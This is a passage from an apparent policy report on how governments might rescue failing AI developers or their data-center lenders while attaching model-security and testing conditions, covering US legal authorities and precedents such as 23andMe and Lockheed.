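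The bonds now lose value. If the building sells for $600 million, bondholders lose $100 million, or about 14 percent. If demand for AI has collapsed and the building sells for only $300 million, they lose about 57 percent, and the prices of similar bonds fall too. A central bank could respond by lending against data-center bonds. It could require fuller disclosure, or accept only bonds backed by buildings whose leases contain certain security terms, but few existing leases are likely to qualify.

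An insurer with $50 billion of assets and $46 billion of obligations has a $4 billion cushion. If it had $5 billion invested in bonds like these, a 14 percent loss on all of them would cost it about $700 million, which the cushion could absorb. A 57 percent loss would cost about $2.9 billion, and regulators would probably intervene. A single developer's missed rent is therefore unlikely to make an insurer fail unless it has lent unusually heavily against that developer's buildings. Otherwise, several tenants would have to fail at about the same time. Feeley thinks this is a real danger because he sees much of the supposedly diversified debt as a bet on four or five tenants.

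Regulators could make the insurer stop paying dividends, raise capital and cut its lending to data centers. But they would get no promises from the developer, which might by then have sold its models in bankruptcy. An official who wants safety conditions would do better to act at the first missed rent payment. However, the best argument for spending public money is the danger to policyholders, which would still be speculative at that point.

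### Passing conditions down through loans and leases

A government that rescues a lender might still be able to impose safety conditions on a developer indirectly. It could guarantee the lender's new data-center loans on condition that the borrowers put safety terms in their leases with developers. Those terms might require the developer to protect its model weights, the files that make up a trained model, to a stated security standard, and to keep records of any training run above a stated size. The borrower, as landlord, could end the lease if the developer broke these terms, and the lender could call in its loan if the borrower ignored the breach.

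In return for guaranteeing the Ohio campus, Nvidia became the exclusive chip supplier for the first half of the site, which limits the chips OpenAI can use there. A public guarantor could ask for security standards in much the same way. But Nvidia had negotiated its terms by the time OpenAI committed to the site, whereas most leases would already be signed when a government stepped in during a crisis.

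A landlord normally can't add duties to a lease with 15 years left unless the tenant agrees. Meta's four-year lease at Hyperion would give its landlord an earlier chance to do so. Owners expect to repay many data-center bonds after about five years, and a new lender could then demand new terms from the owner, but refinancing wouldn't change the tenant's lease. Some computing contracts can be renegotiated sooner. Either side can cancel Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so SpaceX could demand new terms quickly, though Anthropic could leave just as quickly.

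Enforcement is weak even when the terms are in place. A landlord that evicts a developer for poor security loses the rent and may default on its own loan, which hurts the lender that the government has just rescued. The landlord, the lender and the government therefore all have a reason to overlook a breach. The landlord may also not notice one. It can measure electricity use and control the doors, but if the tenant runs its own machines, only the tenant knows what they are computing. Neoclouds and hyperscalers are better placed to keep records because they operate the computers.

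Developers also spread their work across many suppliers. Kahn names six companies from which Anthropic has agreed to buy computing, so a condition on one lender would cover only part of Anthropic's capacity, and Anthropic could train its riskiest models elsewhere. Testing and release decisions are even harder to govern through a lease. The lease could require outside testing of every new model, but the landlord would have to judge whether the tests were good enough, and would risk losing its main tenant if it decided they were not.

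## Checking what else the firm could do

A company that dislikes the government's terms may find money elsewhere, as Boeing did in 2020 when it sold bonds to private investors instead of taking federal aid. An official therefore has to estimate how good the company's best alternative is before drafting conditions. If the burden of the conditions outweighs the rescue's advantage over that alternative, the company would do better to refuse the rescue.

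### Pricing the government's offer

Suppose a data-center company must refinance $20 billion for five years, and private lenders want 14 percent interest. That rate is within the range Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*. Recent AI equipment loans cost from 7 percent, for one backed by a contract with Meta, to 16.9 percent, for one to a campus developer without a firm tenant.

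A federal guarantee would cut the company's interest rate from 14 percent to 6 percent and its yearly interest from $2.8 billion to $1.2 billion, saving it $1.6 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the five years of savings have a present value of about $6.1 billion ($1.6 billion × 3.79). If the 14 percent loan is the company's best alternative, it will accept conditions that cost it up to that amount. If it could not survive at 14 percent, its alternative is bankruptcy, and it would probably accept costlier conditions.

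Now suppose a chip supplier offers to lend at 10 percent. The government's guarantee saves the company only $800 million a year compared with the supplier's loan, so its total advantage falls to about $3.0 billion. The company would have accepted conditions costing $4 billion before this offer, but now it refuses them.

Private rescuers also set conditions, though. If the supplier requires exclusive chip purchases that cost the company $1 billion over the five years, the government's advantage rises back to about $4.0 billion. Officials should ask to see the rival offer in writing, both to count these costs and because a company has an incentive to exaggerate an offer that nobody else has seen.

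### Whether the government can afford to refuse

If the company rejects the conditions, the government must either let it fail or rescue it without them. A threat to let it fail is believable only if failure would hurt the government less than a rescue without conditions.

Suppose officials see a 30 percent chance that the company defaults on the $20 billion loan and expect to recover half of the loan if it does. The guarantee then costs taxpayers $3 billion on average. If the company's failure would cost the public $1 billion in lost taxes and disruption, officials would rather refuse the guarantee, and the company should believe them when they threaten to. If failure would cost $10 billion, the company can reject every condition and wait for officials to give in. Moral hazard makes giving in more costly, but a later administration bears that extra cost.

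A government's threat to refuse a rescue looks fairly believable when only one AI developer is failing. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that no technology company is too big to fail. It also includes the opposing view of the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks public backstops are the natural endpoint if beating China in AI is a matter of survival. An administration that has told voters it must win that race will have trouble persuading a leading developer that it would let the company close.

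When a private rescuer is available, the government can more easily refuse to bail out a company that rejects its safety conditions, because the company would survive without public money. For the same reason, the threat of refusal puts little pressure on the company to accept them. The government has the most leverage when a single company has run out of other offers and the public could bear its failure. An industry-wide crash removes the other offers, but it also makes failure much harder to bear.

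### Help from a supplier

Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio is the largest example so far of a supplier lending its credit to a developer. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported talks on a guarantee of about $250 billion. Lenders would have based their rates on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). The money would have covered the lease and some construction. Nvidia was considering a further $350 billion to finance OpenAI's chip purchases (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus*).

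The deal Nvidia signed on August 17 was much smaller. It caps the guarantee at $105 billion and covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of a planned 8, with an option on the rest. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes a promise about what the buildings will be worth, but NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* also mentions defined portions of the lease and power payments. OpenAI must repay anything Nvidia pays out. The guarantee also starts too late to help a developer that ran short of cash in 2027.

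Nvidia expects each generation of chips installed at the site to bring in $150–200 billion of revenue, so it can accept a risk on the buildings that would make no sense for an ordinary lender. In return it took chip exclusivity. It also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the site's owner (NVIDIA, 2026). It had no commercial reason to ask for outside testing of OpenAI's models.

Supplier finance has limits. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reported worries that such deals create artificial demand for chips. Nvidia rejects the charge of circular financing, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. An analyst quoted in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) said Nvidia's shareholders were uneasy too, and thought the larger guarantee put too much risk on its balance sheet. Nvidia has since turned to outside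 investors, announcing plans with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. In a crash, Nvidia would be losing sales just as its customers asked for help, and those investors would be nervous as well, so a 10 percent offer made in a good year may be gone by the time the company needs it.

The Ohio deal also shows how a government can keep some influence without rescuing anyone. Part of the campus is federal land, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), and the Energy and Commerce departments are involved in developing it. On December 5, SB Energy's planned power plants there still lacked a signed government funding agreement. Pike County (2026) published proposed terms in November. The project would pay $1.5 billion, much of it to local schools,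 in exchange for a 15-year property tax exemption on each building. The county had no final agreement either.

Each of these public bodies can ask for something before it signs. A federal landlord could plausibly demand the same security and record-keeping terms as a government lender. A county is more likely to want money for its schools than reports of AI incidents. A deal of this kind doesn't affect OpenAI's earlier safety promises, since the company and its managers stay the same. OpenAI can drop the voluntary ones as easily as before.

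### A sale to a hyperscaler, or the loss of the staff

A hyperscaler might buy a failing developer outright. It would get the model weights and computing contracts, and would apply its own safety policies to the models. The developer's published promises would lapse unless the buyer adopted them or a contract or law bound the buyer to them.

The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department review large mergers in advance and can sue to stop one that may substantially reduce competition. They often settle for conditions instead, but those conditions have to address competition. The agencies could require a buyer to keep supplying rival developers with computing power, but they would struggle to defend a model-testing requirement in court. They also have some informal influence because they can delay a deal, and a company running out of cash cannot wait through a long investigation.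 The failing-firm defense weakens that influence if the company can show that no less harmful buyer exists.

A hyperscaler can also hire a company's staff without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Britain's competition regulator decided that the arrangement counted as a merger it could review, then cleared it. OpenAI came close to losing its staff to Microsoft in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and nearly all its employees threatened to move there.

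Albergotti takes that episode as evidence that technology companies are groups of talented people, and that failure usefully disperses them. He is right that the staff can move within days. But the debts, leases and model weights stay behind with the creditors. The safety promises also stay with the old company, which has hardly anyone left to carry them out. This may have mattered little in Inflection's case, because it and Microsoft had both made the same voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The loss would be greater if the buyer had made no such commitments.

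Hiring also complicates the bargaining rule, because the company's executives may have a better outside option than the company does. An executive with an offer from Microsoft might reject conditions that the lenders would accept to save their loans. In that case, officials should bring the lenders into the talks, since lenders can often force a change of management once the company has broken its loan terms.

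### New shares and Gulf money

Selling shares is a strong alternative for a developer whose investors still believe in it. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. At that price, OpenAI could raise $20 billion by selling about 2.3 percent of itself. If its value fell by 80 percent, raising the same amount would mean selling about 10.5 percent. That would be painful for existing owners, but they might still prefer it to a government veto over new models. After a fall like that, however, there may be no buyers for $20 billion of shares at any price the owners would accept.

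The government's influence over a share sale comes mainly from securities law, which requires a company to disclose serious risks and lets the SEC act against misleading statements. Going public can therefore give earlier safety promises slightly more force. A company that falsely tells investors it tests every model before release risks penalties and lawsuits. But it can avoid that risk by promising less, and securities law doesn't require it to test anything.

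Government-owned investment funds in the Gulf might buy when other investors won't, because they invest partly for national purposes. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal body led by the Treasury, can review purchases that give a foreign buyer control of an American company, and some smaller stakes that bring a board seat or access to sensitive technology. It can insist on binding conditions, and the president can block a deal. A small stake without votes or such access may be outside the committee's authority.

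The committee's conditions have to address a threat to national security arising from the purchase. A condition that keeps the new owner away from model weights clearly qualifies, but one that requires outside testing of every model is harder to connect to who owns the shares. If the fund wants something in its home country in return, such as a data center full of advanced American chips, the Commerce Department also has a say, because the chips would need an export license. Neither power requires the company to keep its earlier safety promises, and a new owner with a large stake could press it to abandon some.

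### Who gets the models in Chapter 11

A bankruptcy filing stops creditors from seizing a company's property while the company keeps operating under court supervision. The company then reorganizes its debts or sells its assets, often at auction. Governments have sometimes financed and steered this process, as the United States did with two carmakers in 2009. This discussion covers what happens when private creditors run it.

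The weights would normally go to the highest acceptable bidder, and lenders with a claim on them would be paid first from the proceeds. But weights are files, so selling one copy does not retrieve the others. Bankruptcy law generally lets a company that already licenses a technology keep using it, so a cloud partner with a license to the models could keep running them after the sale. Most of the chips would not be auctioned, because developers rent much of their computing power. The chips' owners would take them back, or the buyer would take over the rental contracts. Staff can leave at any time, and a bidder who wants the models may not want to hire the people who tested them.

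No leading AI developer has collapsed, but one of Anthropic's large shareholders has. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, bought 8 percent of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021 and collapsed the next year. Posters soon asked who would end up with the shares in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*. One answered that Anthropic's governing documents would decide that, that the shares might carry no votes, and that FTX would find it very hard to get its money back. The poster was right about the documents and the votes, but FTX did get its money back.

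In February 2024, a judge let FTX sell its stake in Anthropic (Blockworks, *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*). FTX's lawyers had argued that being free to choose the timing and method of each sale would help it raise cash, according to an earlier Blockworks article. Raising cash is what a bankrupt company's managers are supposed to do. They sold two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, Unchained reported. The buyers included Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity, but the largest share went to an investment company linked to the government of Abu Dhabi.

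The only protections came from Anthropic's own arrangements. The shares carried no votes, according to CryptoRank. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* reported that the founders could reject buyers and that Anthropic ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. These restrictions worked because Anthropic was financially healthy and someone was there to use them. If Anthropic itself had been bankrupt, its founders would have had much less power to turn away a high bidder, and the sale would have included the model weights.

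The 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, is a closer guide to what would happen to a developer's promises. The company held DNA data on about 13 million customers and had repeatedly assured them that they controlled it, but had warned in its privacy statement that a buyer might acquire the data along with the business. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *In re 23andMe Holding Co.*, more than 30 states objected to the sale, and an independent privacy ombudsman reviewed it. He could not say with certainty whether the sale was consistent with the company's privacy policies.

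The winning bidder, a nonprofit run by 23andMe's co-founder, paid $305 million and agreed to keep the existing privacy policy. It also promised not to share personal data with insurance companies, accepted limits on selling the business again, and agreed to obey privacy laws that might exempt nonprofits. The ombudsman had wanted each customer's separate consent before the transfer, but the judge approved a deal that instead gave customers notice and let them delete their data. Because the bidder that made these promises also offered the most money, the case doesn't show whether a court would accept a lower bid to protect the public.

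The states could bargain because many had laws restricting the transfer of genetic data. 23andMe argued that bankruptcy law overrode those restrictions, but the judge concluded that a for-profit company selling its assets generally has to comply with them. A developer's safety policy has weaker legal protection. It is usually a promise to the public, the company can amend it, and bankruptcy law provides for a privacy ombudsman but not a safety ombudsman.

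OpenAI is a partial exception, because it made safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. Those officials could object to a sale in court, as the states did with 23andMe, though a buyer would probably argue that the commitments bound only OpenAI. Merger and foreign investment reviews also continue during a bankruptcy, but the usual 30-day waiting period for a merger shrinks to 15 days when a bankrupt company sells its assets. An agency that wants safety terms from the buyer would therefore need to have them ready before the auction.

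## Finding a legal power to act under US law

Federal officials need a statute that lets them lend, guarantee or buy, and most also need money Congress has already appropriated. Existing law gives them considerable power to help a large lender to the AI industry, but very little to help an AI developer.

### Federal Reserve emergency lending

The Federal Reserve is the obvious place to turn first because it can lend huge sums within days without an appropriation. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances". According to the Congressional Research Service, five members of the Fed's board must vote for the loans. Borrowers must offer satisfactory collateral and be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere. The Treasury secretary must approve each program.

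The Fed used section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act to rescue AIG in 2008. The Federal Reserve (2015) acknowledged that the Dodd-Frank Act had since ended its authority to lend to a particular firm to keep it out of bankruptcy. Under section 13(3), the Fed can now lend only through programs open to a broad class of borrowers, and never to an insolvent one. Its rules require that at least five borrowers be eligible and that the program supply cash to an identifiable part of the financial system. A borrower is insolvent if it is in bankruptcy or has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts over the previous 90 days.

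It would be easy to find five American companies that train frontier models. But the rules also exclude any program designed to save specific companies from bankruptcy, and AI developers are not part of the financial system. A developer might have a better chance under a program for large companies generally. However, when the Fed bought corporate bonds in 2020, it mostly chose companies with investment-grade ratings, which OpenAI lacks.

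Data-center lenders fit the law much better. Business Law Today's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* lists a crisis program that lent to investors who bought bonds backed by consumer and business loans. In a similar program, the Fed might lend an investor $85 million toward $100 million of data-center bonds, with only the bonds as security. If the investor gave up the bonds instead of repaying the loan, and the bonds sold for $70 million, the investor and the Fed would each lose $15 million, unless the Treasury had agreed to cover the Fed's share.

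The statute lets the board set "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" on these loans. That wording probably covers the disclosure and lease-security terms suggested earlier, since both affect what the bonds are worth. But the board would struggle to explain how outside testing of a tenant's models helps supply cash to the bond market.

*No More Bailouts* (Epstein and Jarsulic, 2026) calls Dodd-Frank "riddled with loopholes" and urges Congress to bar Fed support for failing AI firms and their creditors, while still letting the Fed cut interest rates and keep the payment system running. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* reports that the House has twice passed bills to narrow section 13(3) further. Janet Yellen, then Fed chair, objected that such limits would practically repeal the Fed's remaining power to act in a crisis.

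### Orderly liquidation and the Exchange Stabilization Fund

If a large financial company is failing and its bankruptcy would threaten financial stability, the Treasury secretary can hand it to the FDIC for orderly liquidation under the Dodd-Frank Act. The secretary must consult the president and normally needs two-thirds votes from the boards of the Fed and the FDIC. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep essential operations going, but it must then wind the company up and remove the managers responsible. If selling the company's assets doesn't repay the Treasury, other large financial companies cover the difference.

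The law covers bank holding companies, firms the Fed supervises, and companies that get at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities. A large private credit firm could qualify, but OpenAI and CoreWeave could not. A failing life insurer would normally go through its state's own procedure. The FDIC has separate powers for insured banks, and it used them to guarantee the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank.

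Orderly liquidation leaves little room for AI safety terms. The FDIC would control the failed lender's data-center loans, but it has to get as much as it can for them, so it could hardly accept a lower price from a buyer who promised to supervise the tenants' AI models.

The Exchange Stabilization Fund is a pool of Treasury money for managing the dollar's exchange rate. The secretary can use it with the president's approval and without a vote in Congress. It recently underwrote a currency swap with Argentina, according to Axios' *Trump is getting creative to bypass Congress* (2026). The Treasury has also used the fund for purposes further removed from exchange rates. It guaranteed money market funds in 2008, and Congress responded by banning only that use. In 2020 it used the fund to cover possible losses on Fed lending programs.

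The fund could therefore cover the Fed's $15 million loss in the bond example. It has tens of billions of dollars, but a direct loan to an AI developer would be very hard to connect with exchange rates. The statute does not mention safety conditions, so the secretary would have to negotiate them without clear authority from Congress.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 probably offers the most promising power for helping a frontier developer. It lets the president make loans, guarantee private loans and buy goods to expand production essential to national defense. The president can delegate decisions on loans and guarantees to department heads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a guarantee can support a contractor, a provider of critical infrastructure "or other person" who helps with such production.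 A developer that supplies the military could plausibly qualify, as could a data-center owner. The guarantee would protect whoever made the new loan, but not lenders with older loans to the same company.

Presidents interpret "national defense" broadly under the Defense Production Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Cato Institute's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned the law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries.

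The repayment test is a bigger obstacle for a company in distress. Outside a national emergency, officials must find that the borrower can't get credit on reasonable terms but has the earnings and collateral to give reasonable assurance of repayment. A failing developer could easily show that it can't get credit, but it might well lack the earnings or collateral to give that assurance.

The president must also notify congressional committees before guarantees for a given purpose pass $50 million in total, and purchases and subsidies above that level need an act of Congress. But the president can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to prevent a serious shortfall. President Biden waived them in 2023 and President Trump did so repeatedly in April 2026, so the requirements would be unlikely to stop a determined administration.

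The more practical limit is money. Congress provided $1 billion in 2025, and the energy projects Roll Call lists could use as much as $592 million of it, which would leave about $400 million. That could support a much larger guarantee, because federal budget rules require an agency to have an appropriation only for the loss it expects. If officials expect to lose 15 percent of a guarantee, as in the earlier refinancing example, $400 million supports about $2.7 billion. If they expect to lose only 1 percent, it supports $40 billion, so an administration that wanted a rescue would have a strong incentive to prefer the lower estimate.

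The Act's loan and guarantee powers are also about to expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap funding law, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. When Congress let most of the Act lapse for a time in 2025, agencies could not award new priority contracts but could keep carrying out existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The provision that let existing contracts continue would also protect a guarantee signed before the deadline.

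A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act for five years. The bill would end the president's power to waive the notice requirements, but it would also remove the requirement for an act of Congress to approve large purchases. It would keep the government's stake in any company below 15 percent and allow share purchases only when the company can't raise equity privately on commercially reasonable terms. That last condition would, in effect, limit government shareholdings to situations close to a rescue.

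An agency could attach security and testing terms to aid under the Defense Production Act if it could connect them to defense, which is easiest for a model the military uses. It could require some reporting without a rescue, because the Act lets the president demand information from companies. The Biden administration used that power in 2023 to order developers to report their safety tests, though Trump later revoked the order. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, whereas a loan covenant could carry a far larger penalty.

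The Act can also compel a company to accept government contracts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president might use this power to take control of frontier AI development, but notes that experts dispute whether that would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

### Loans for power, minerals and chips

The Energy Department can lend to energy projects, including power plants and grid upgrades, if the energy secretary finds a reasonable prospect of repayment. On paper it can lend hundreds of billions of dollars, and some of its lending already helps the AI industry indirectly. In 2025 it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. But a loan to a power company wouldn't help an AI developer that can't pay its staff, and the department would have trouble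 justifying loan conditions on a distant customer's AI models.

The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital makes loans and guarantees for technologies on a list set by Congress, such as chip manufacturing equipment. In 2025 Congress gave it $500 million to cover the expected losses on up to $100 billion of lending for critical minerals and related industries. If the office lent the full amount, the money would cover losses of only half a percent. The office could reasonably require borrowers to protect sensitive technology, but covering a developer's operating losses would require a very broad reading of its purpose.

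The Commerce Department awards CHIPS Act money for plants that make chips and the materials and equipment they need. Congress wrote some conditions into the law, including a power to recover money from recipients that expand advanced chip production in China. The department used the Act to take its stake in Intel. Datta suggests in *Evaluating a new tool* that the department relied on a broad reading of a clause allowing "other transactions", since only the Development Finance Corporation, which invests mainly abroad, has explicit authority to buy shares.

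Experts quoted by Semafor doubted that the Intel model would carry over to AI companies because they are worth so much more. The government got 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. The same percentage of OpenAI, at its June value of $852 billion, would cost about $84 billion.

### Ordinary contracts

Any agency with money and a need for AI services can buy them from a struggling developer. This gives the agency more say over safety than most loans would, because a buyer can specify the testing, security and incident reporting it wants for the product. But federal law generally forbids paying before delivery unless a statute allows it, so a contract delivers cash slowly. A $2 billion contract spread evenly over five years would bring in $400 million a year, or 1 percent of the $40 billion shortfall OpenAI expects in 2027.

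### Which powers reach a lender and which reach a developer

| Power | Data-center lender | Frontier developer | Room for AI safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed emergency lending | Yes, in a program for many borrowers | Only in a broad program, and only if solvent | Some, on security and disclosure |
| Orderly liquidation | Yes, if large and mainly financial | No | Very little |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Indirectly, by covering Fed losses | Very hard to justify | Uncertain |
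| Defense Production Act | Protects new loans only | Plausible, but money is short | Moderate, if tied to defense |
| Energy Department loans | No | No, only its power suppliers | Very little |
| Office of Strategic Capital | Protects new loans only | Doubtful | Some, on security |
| CHIPS Act | No | No | Some, for chip makers |
| Ordinary contracts | No | Yes, for services an agency needs | Strong, for what the agency buys |

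### Whether rescuing one developer needs a new law

A full rescue of a single frontier developer would almost certainly need a new act of Congress, but a smaller rescue might not. The government could combine a guarantee of a few billion dollars with new contracts, while a Fed program kept the developer's landlords in business. That might get the company through a bad quarter, but it wouldn't cover a $40 billion shortfall unless officials used an implausibly low estimate of losses.

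An executive order can't supply the missing legal power. The AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* notes that a July 2025 order told the commerce secretary to start an initiative offering financial support to data-center projects. But Congress controls how much money is available for that support.

In 2008, the Treasury lent bank rescue money to carmakers after a separate rescue bill failed in the Senate. The bank rescue law authorized help for "financial institutions", but defined them as "any institution, including, but not limited to" banks and similar firms, and officials relied on that wording to include carmakers. The courts never settled whether this was legal. When Indiana pension funds challenged the use of the money during Chrysler's bankruptcy, an appeals court held that they had no standing, and the Supreme Court later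 vacated the ruling because the sale of Chrysler's assets was complete.

So a president may be able to stretch the definition of who qualifies for help. But in 2008 Congress had just authorized $700 billion, and the authority to buy assets with it expired in 2010. The closest equivalent today may be the Office of Strategic Capital's $100 billion lending limit, though calling an AI developer a "related industry" of critical minerals would stretch the law further than the reading used for carmakers did. The Pentagon has also requested about $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act funding for 2027, mostly for other purposes. If Congress approved that money in loose terms, a president would have much more to redirect.

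A lawsuit might not stop a rescue in time. Taxpayers usually can't sue over federal spending, so the challenge would probably have to come from a rival developer that the rescue harmed. Datta quotes the lawyer Peter Harrell's view that the executive branch may well be able to act on such interpretations unless Congress intervenes. Congress could also refuse to cooperate. In 1970 the Nixon administration planned a $200 million guarantee for Penn Central under the Defense Production Act, but dropped it when leaders in Congress objected.

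The precedent matters most if Congress passes an emergency law for lenders. Unless that law carefully defines who may receive the money, a president could also use it to rescue a developer, without the safety conditions Congress might have demanded in a separate bill. Lawmakers could either explicitly exclude developers or make them eligible on stated terms.

Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters took a different approach in October 2026 by proposing a resolution against rescuing AI companies or their lenders. The resolution would have Congress refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" and help the Americans harmed by a crash instead (Casar, 2026). But *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) points out that the resolution is nonbinding. Even if the House adopted it, the Fed and the president would keep all their current powers.

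### What the conditions may demand

An agency can impose only the conditions that Congress has authorized, either specifically or through a general power to set terms. Judges have become stricter about this since 2024, when the Supreme Court told them to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In 2025 a federal judge in Seattle blocked the administration from attaching immigration and diversity terms to housing and transport grants, largely because Congress had not authorized those terms.

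Datta argues that agencies can ask for stock warrants without explicit permission because they have a duty to protect taxpayers. The same reasoning supports requiring developers to guard their model weights, which may be their most valuable collateral. It gives much weaker support for delaying a model's release, because a delay would slow repayment.

Conditions should also relate to the purpose of the program. The Supreme Court has required this of conditions on federal grants to states since *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a case about highway money and the drinking age. Private borrowers don't get exactly the same protection, but they can ask a court to strike down an unrelated term as arbitrary. A rule about AI testing is therefore a poor fit for an energy loan. GAO's advice to write a rescue's aims into the statute also has legal as well as practical value for this reason.

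Companies often accept terms they might defeat in court. Datta thinks some of the government's veto rights over U.S. Steel have little to do with national security, but the companies agreed to them to get their merger approved. A company about to run out of cash has even less time to sue, though it could still sue after it recovered.

The First Amendment also limits what Congress itself can demand. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV. The government may choose which activities its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the funded program.

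A rescue loan that keeps a whole company in business arguably pays for everything the company does, so it is hard to say what lies outside the program. The government might claim that it may therefore set terms for all the company's speech. The Court anticipated that argument and warned that the First Amendment would be "reduced to a simple semantic exercise" if officials could define a program however they liked.

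Testing terms are the safest under this rule. Requiring a company to give outside testers access to a model, or to fix a dangerous security flaw, mainly regulates what the company does. Banning it from publishing a model's weights until the model passes a test is riskier, because some courts have treated published computer code as speech.

The legal risk of a disclosure condition depends largely on what the company must disclose and to whom. Confidential reports to an agency about incidents, security breaches or test results should be fairly safe, since they are factual and many industries already file similar reports. Public reports on disputed subjects are more vulnerable. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A condition forcing a developer to declare publicly that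 advanced AI threatens humanity would closely resemble the anti-prostitution pledge.

Terms on model outputs are hardest to defend when they concern opinions. A July 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral". The government has wide latitude to specify what it buys for its own use, but applying the same rule to every model a rescued developer sold to the public would probably conflict with the 2013 decision. A narrow term barring models from helping users build biological weapons has a much better chance because it targets a specific danger, regardless of viewpoint.

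Courts have not settled whether a model's outputs are protected speech. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech. Until higher courts decide, officials would be wise to put any terms on outputs or public statements in separate clauses, so that a judge could strike one down and leave the testing and security terms in force.

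## Setting terms before the money moves: Lockheed in 1971 and Chrysler in 1979

Congress passed a separate act to rescue each company, so it could write the conditions itself instead of relying on an older law. It let Lockheed borrow on fairly light terms. Eight years later, Congress required Chrysler to find about $2 billion in help and savings elsewhere before the government would guarantee its loans.

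### Lockheed's guarantee

Lockheed, one of the largest US military contractors, decided in the mid-1960s to build airliners again. It underestimated the cost of its new plane, the L-1011 TriStar, and disputes over several military contracts cost it another $484 million. GAO thought Lockheed could probably still have managed without public help if Rolls-Royce, the British maker of the TriStar's engines, had not collapsed in February 1971. The British government would not promise engines until it knew the plane would go ahead, and Lockheed's talks with its banks about a $600 million financing package broke down.

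In August 1971 Congress authorized up to $250 million in loan guarantees. The bill passed the Senate by one vote. Supporters feared that a Lockheed bankruptcy would cost about 60,000 jobs. Several people involved later told GAO that the banks would eventually have found a way to keep the company running without the guarantees. With the guarantees in place, the banks restructured $400 million of credit and airlines paid $100 million in advance for their planes.

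Congress's *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* put a board in charge, made up of the Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the SEC. Lockheed could not pay dividends on its common stock while it owed guaranteed debt, unless the board waived the ban. The government's claim on the collateral came ahead of the banks', even for collateral that secured their earlier loans. The board could also block asset sales that might affect repayment. If it blamed Lockheed's trouble on imprudent managers, it had to demand management changes before guaranteeing any loans. Daniel Haughton, who had headed the company since 1967, kept his job.

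The act also required GAO to audit Lockheed's books, but the audit had not begun by September 21, when GAO (1971) wrote to the board that it was anxious to start because Lockheed had already received a substantial part of the loan.

The terms protected taxpayers. Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in 1974, and in October 1977 its banks replaced what remained with an ordinary credit line, about 11 weeks before the guarantee was due to expire. The board collected $26.5 million in fees. After adding interest and subtracting expenses, it had $30.5 million to hand to the Treasury, according to Elmer Staats, then the head of GAO, in *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1978).

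### The bribes the board did not find

On August 1, 1975, Lockheed admitted making secret payments abroad. It had paid sales agents $202 million in commissions since 1970, including at least $22 million for bribes to foreign officials and contributions to foreign political parties. Lockheed's outside auditors forced the admission by refusing to certify its accounts without it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bribery Overseas* (1975). The board had been overseeing the company for four years and knew nothing about the payments. Haughton acknowledged that some of the money helped sell the TriStar, the plane the guaranteed loans were helping to finance.

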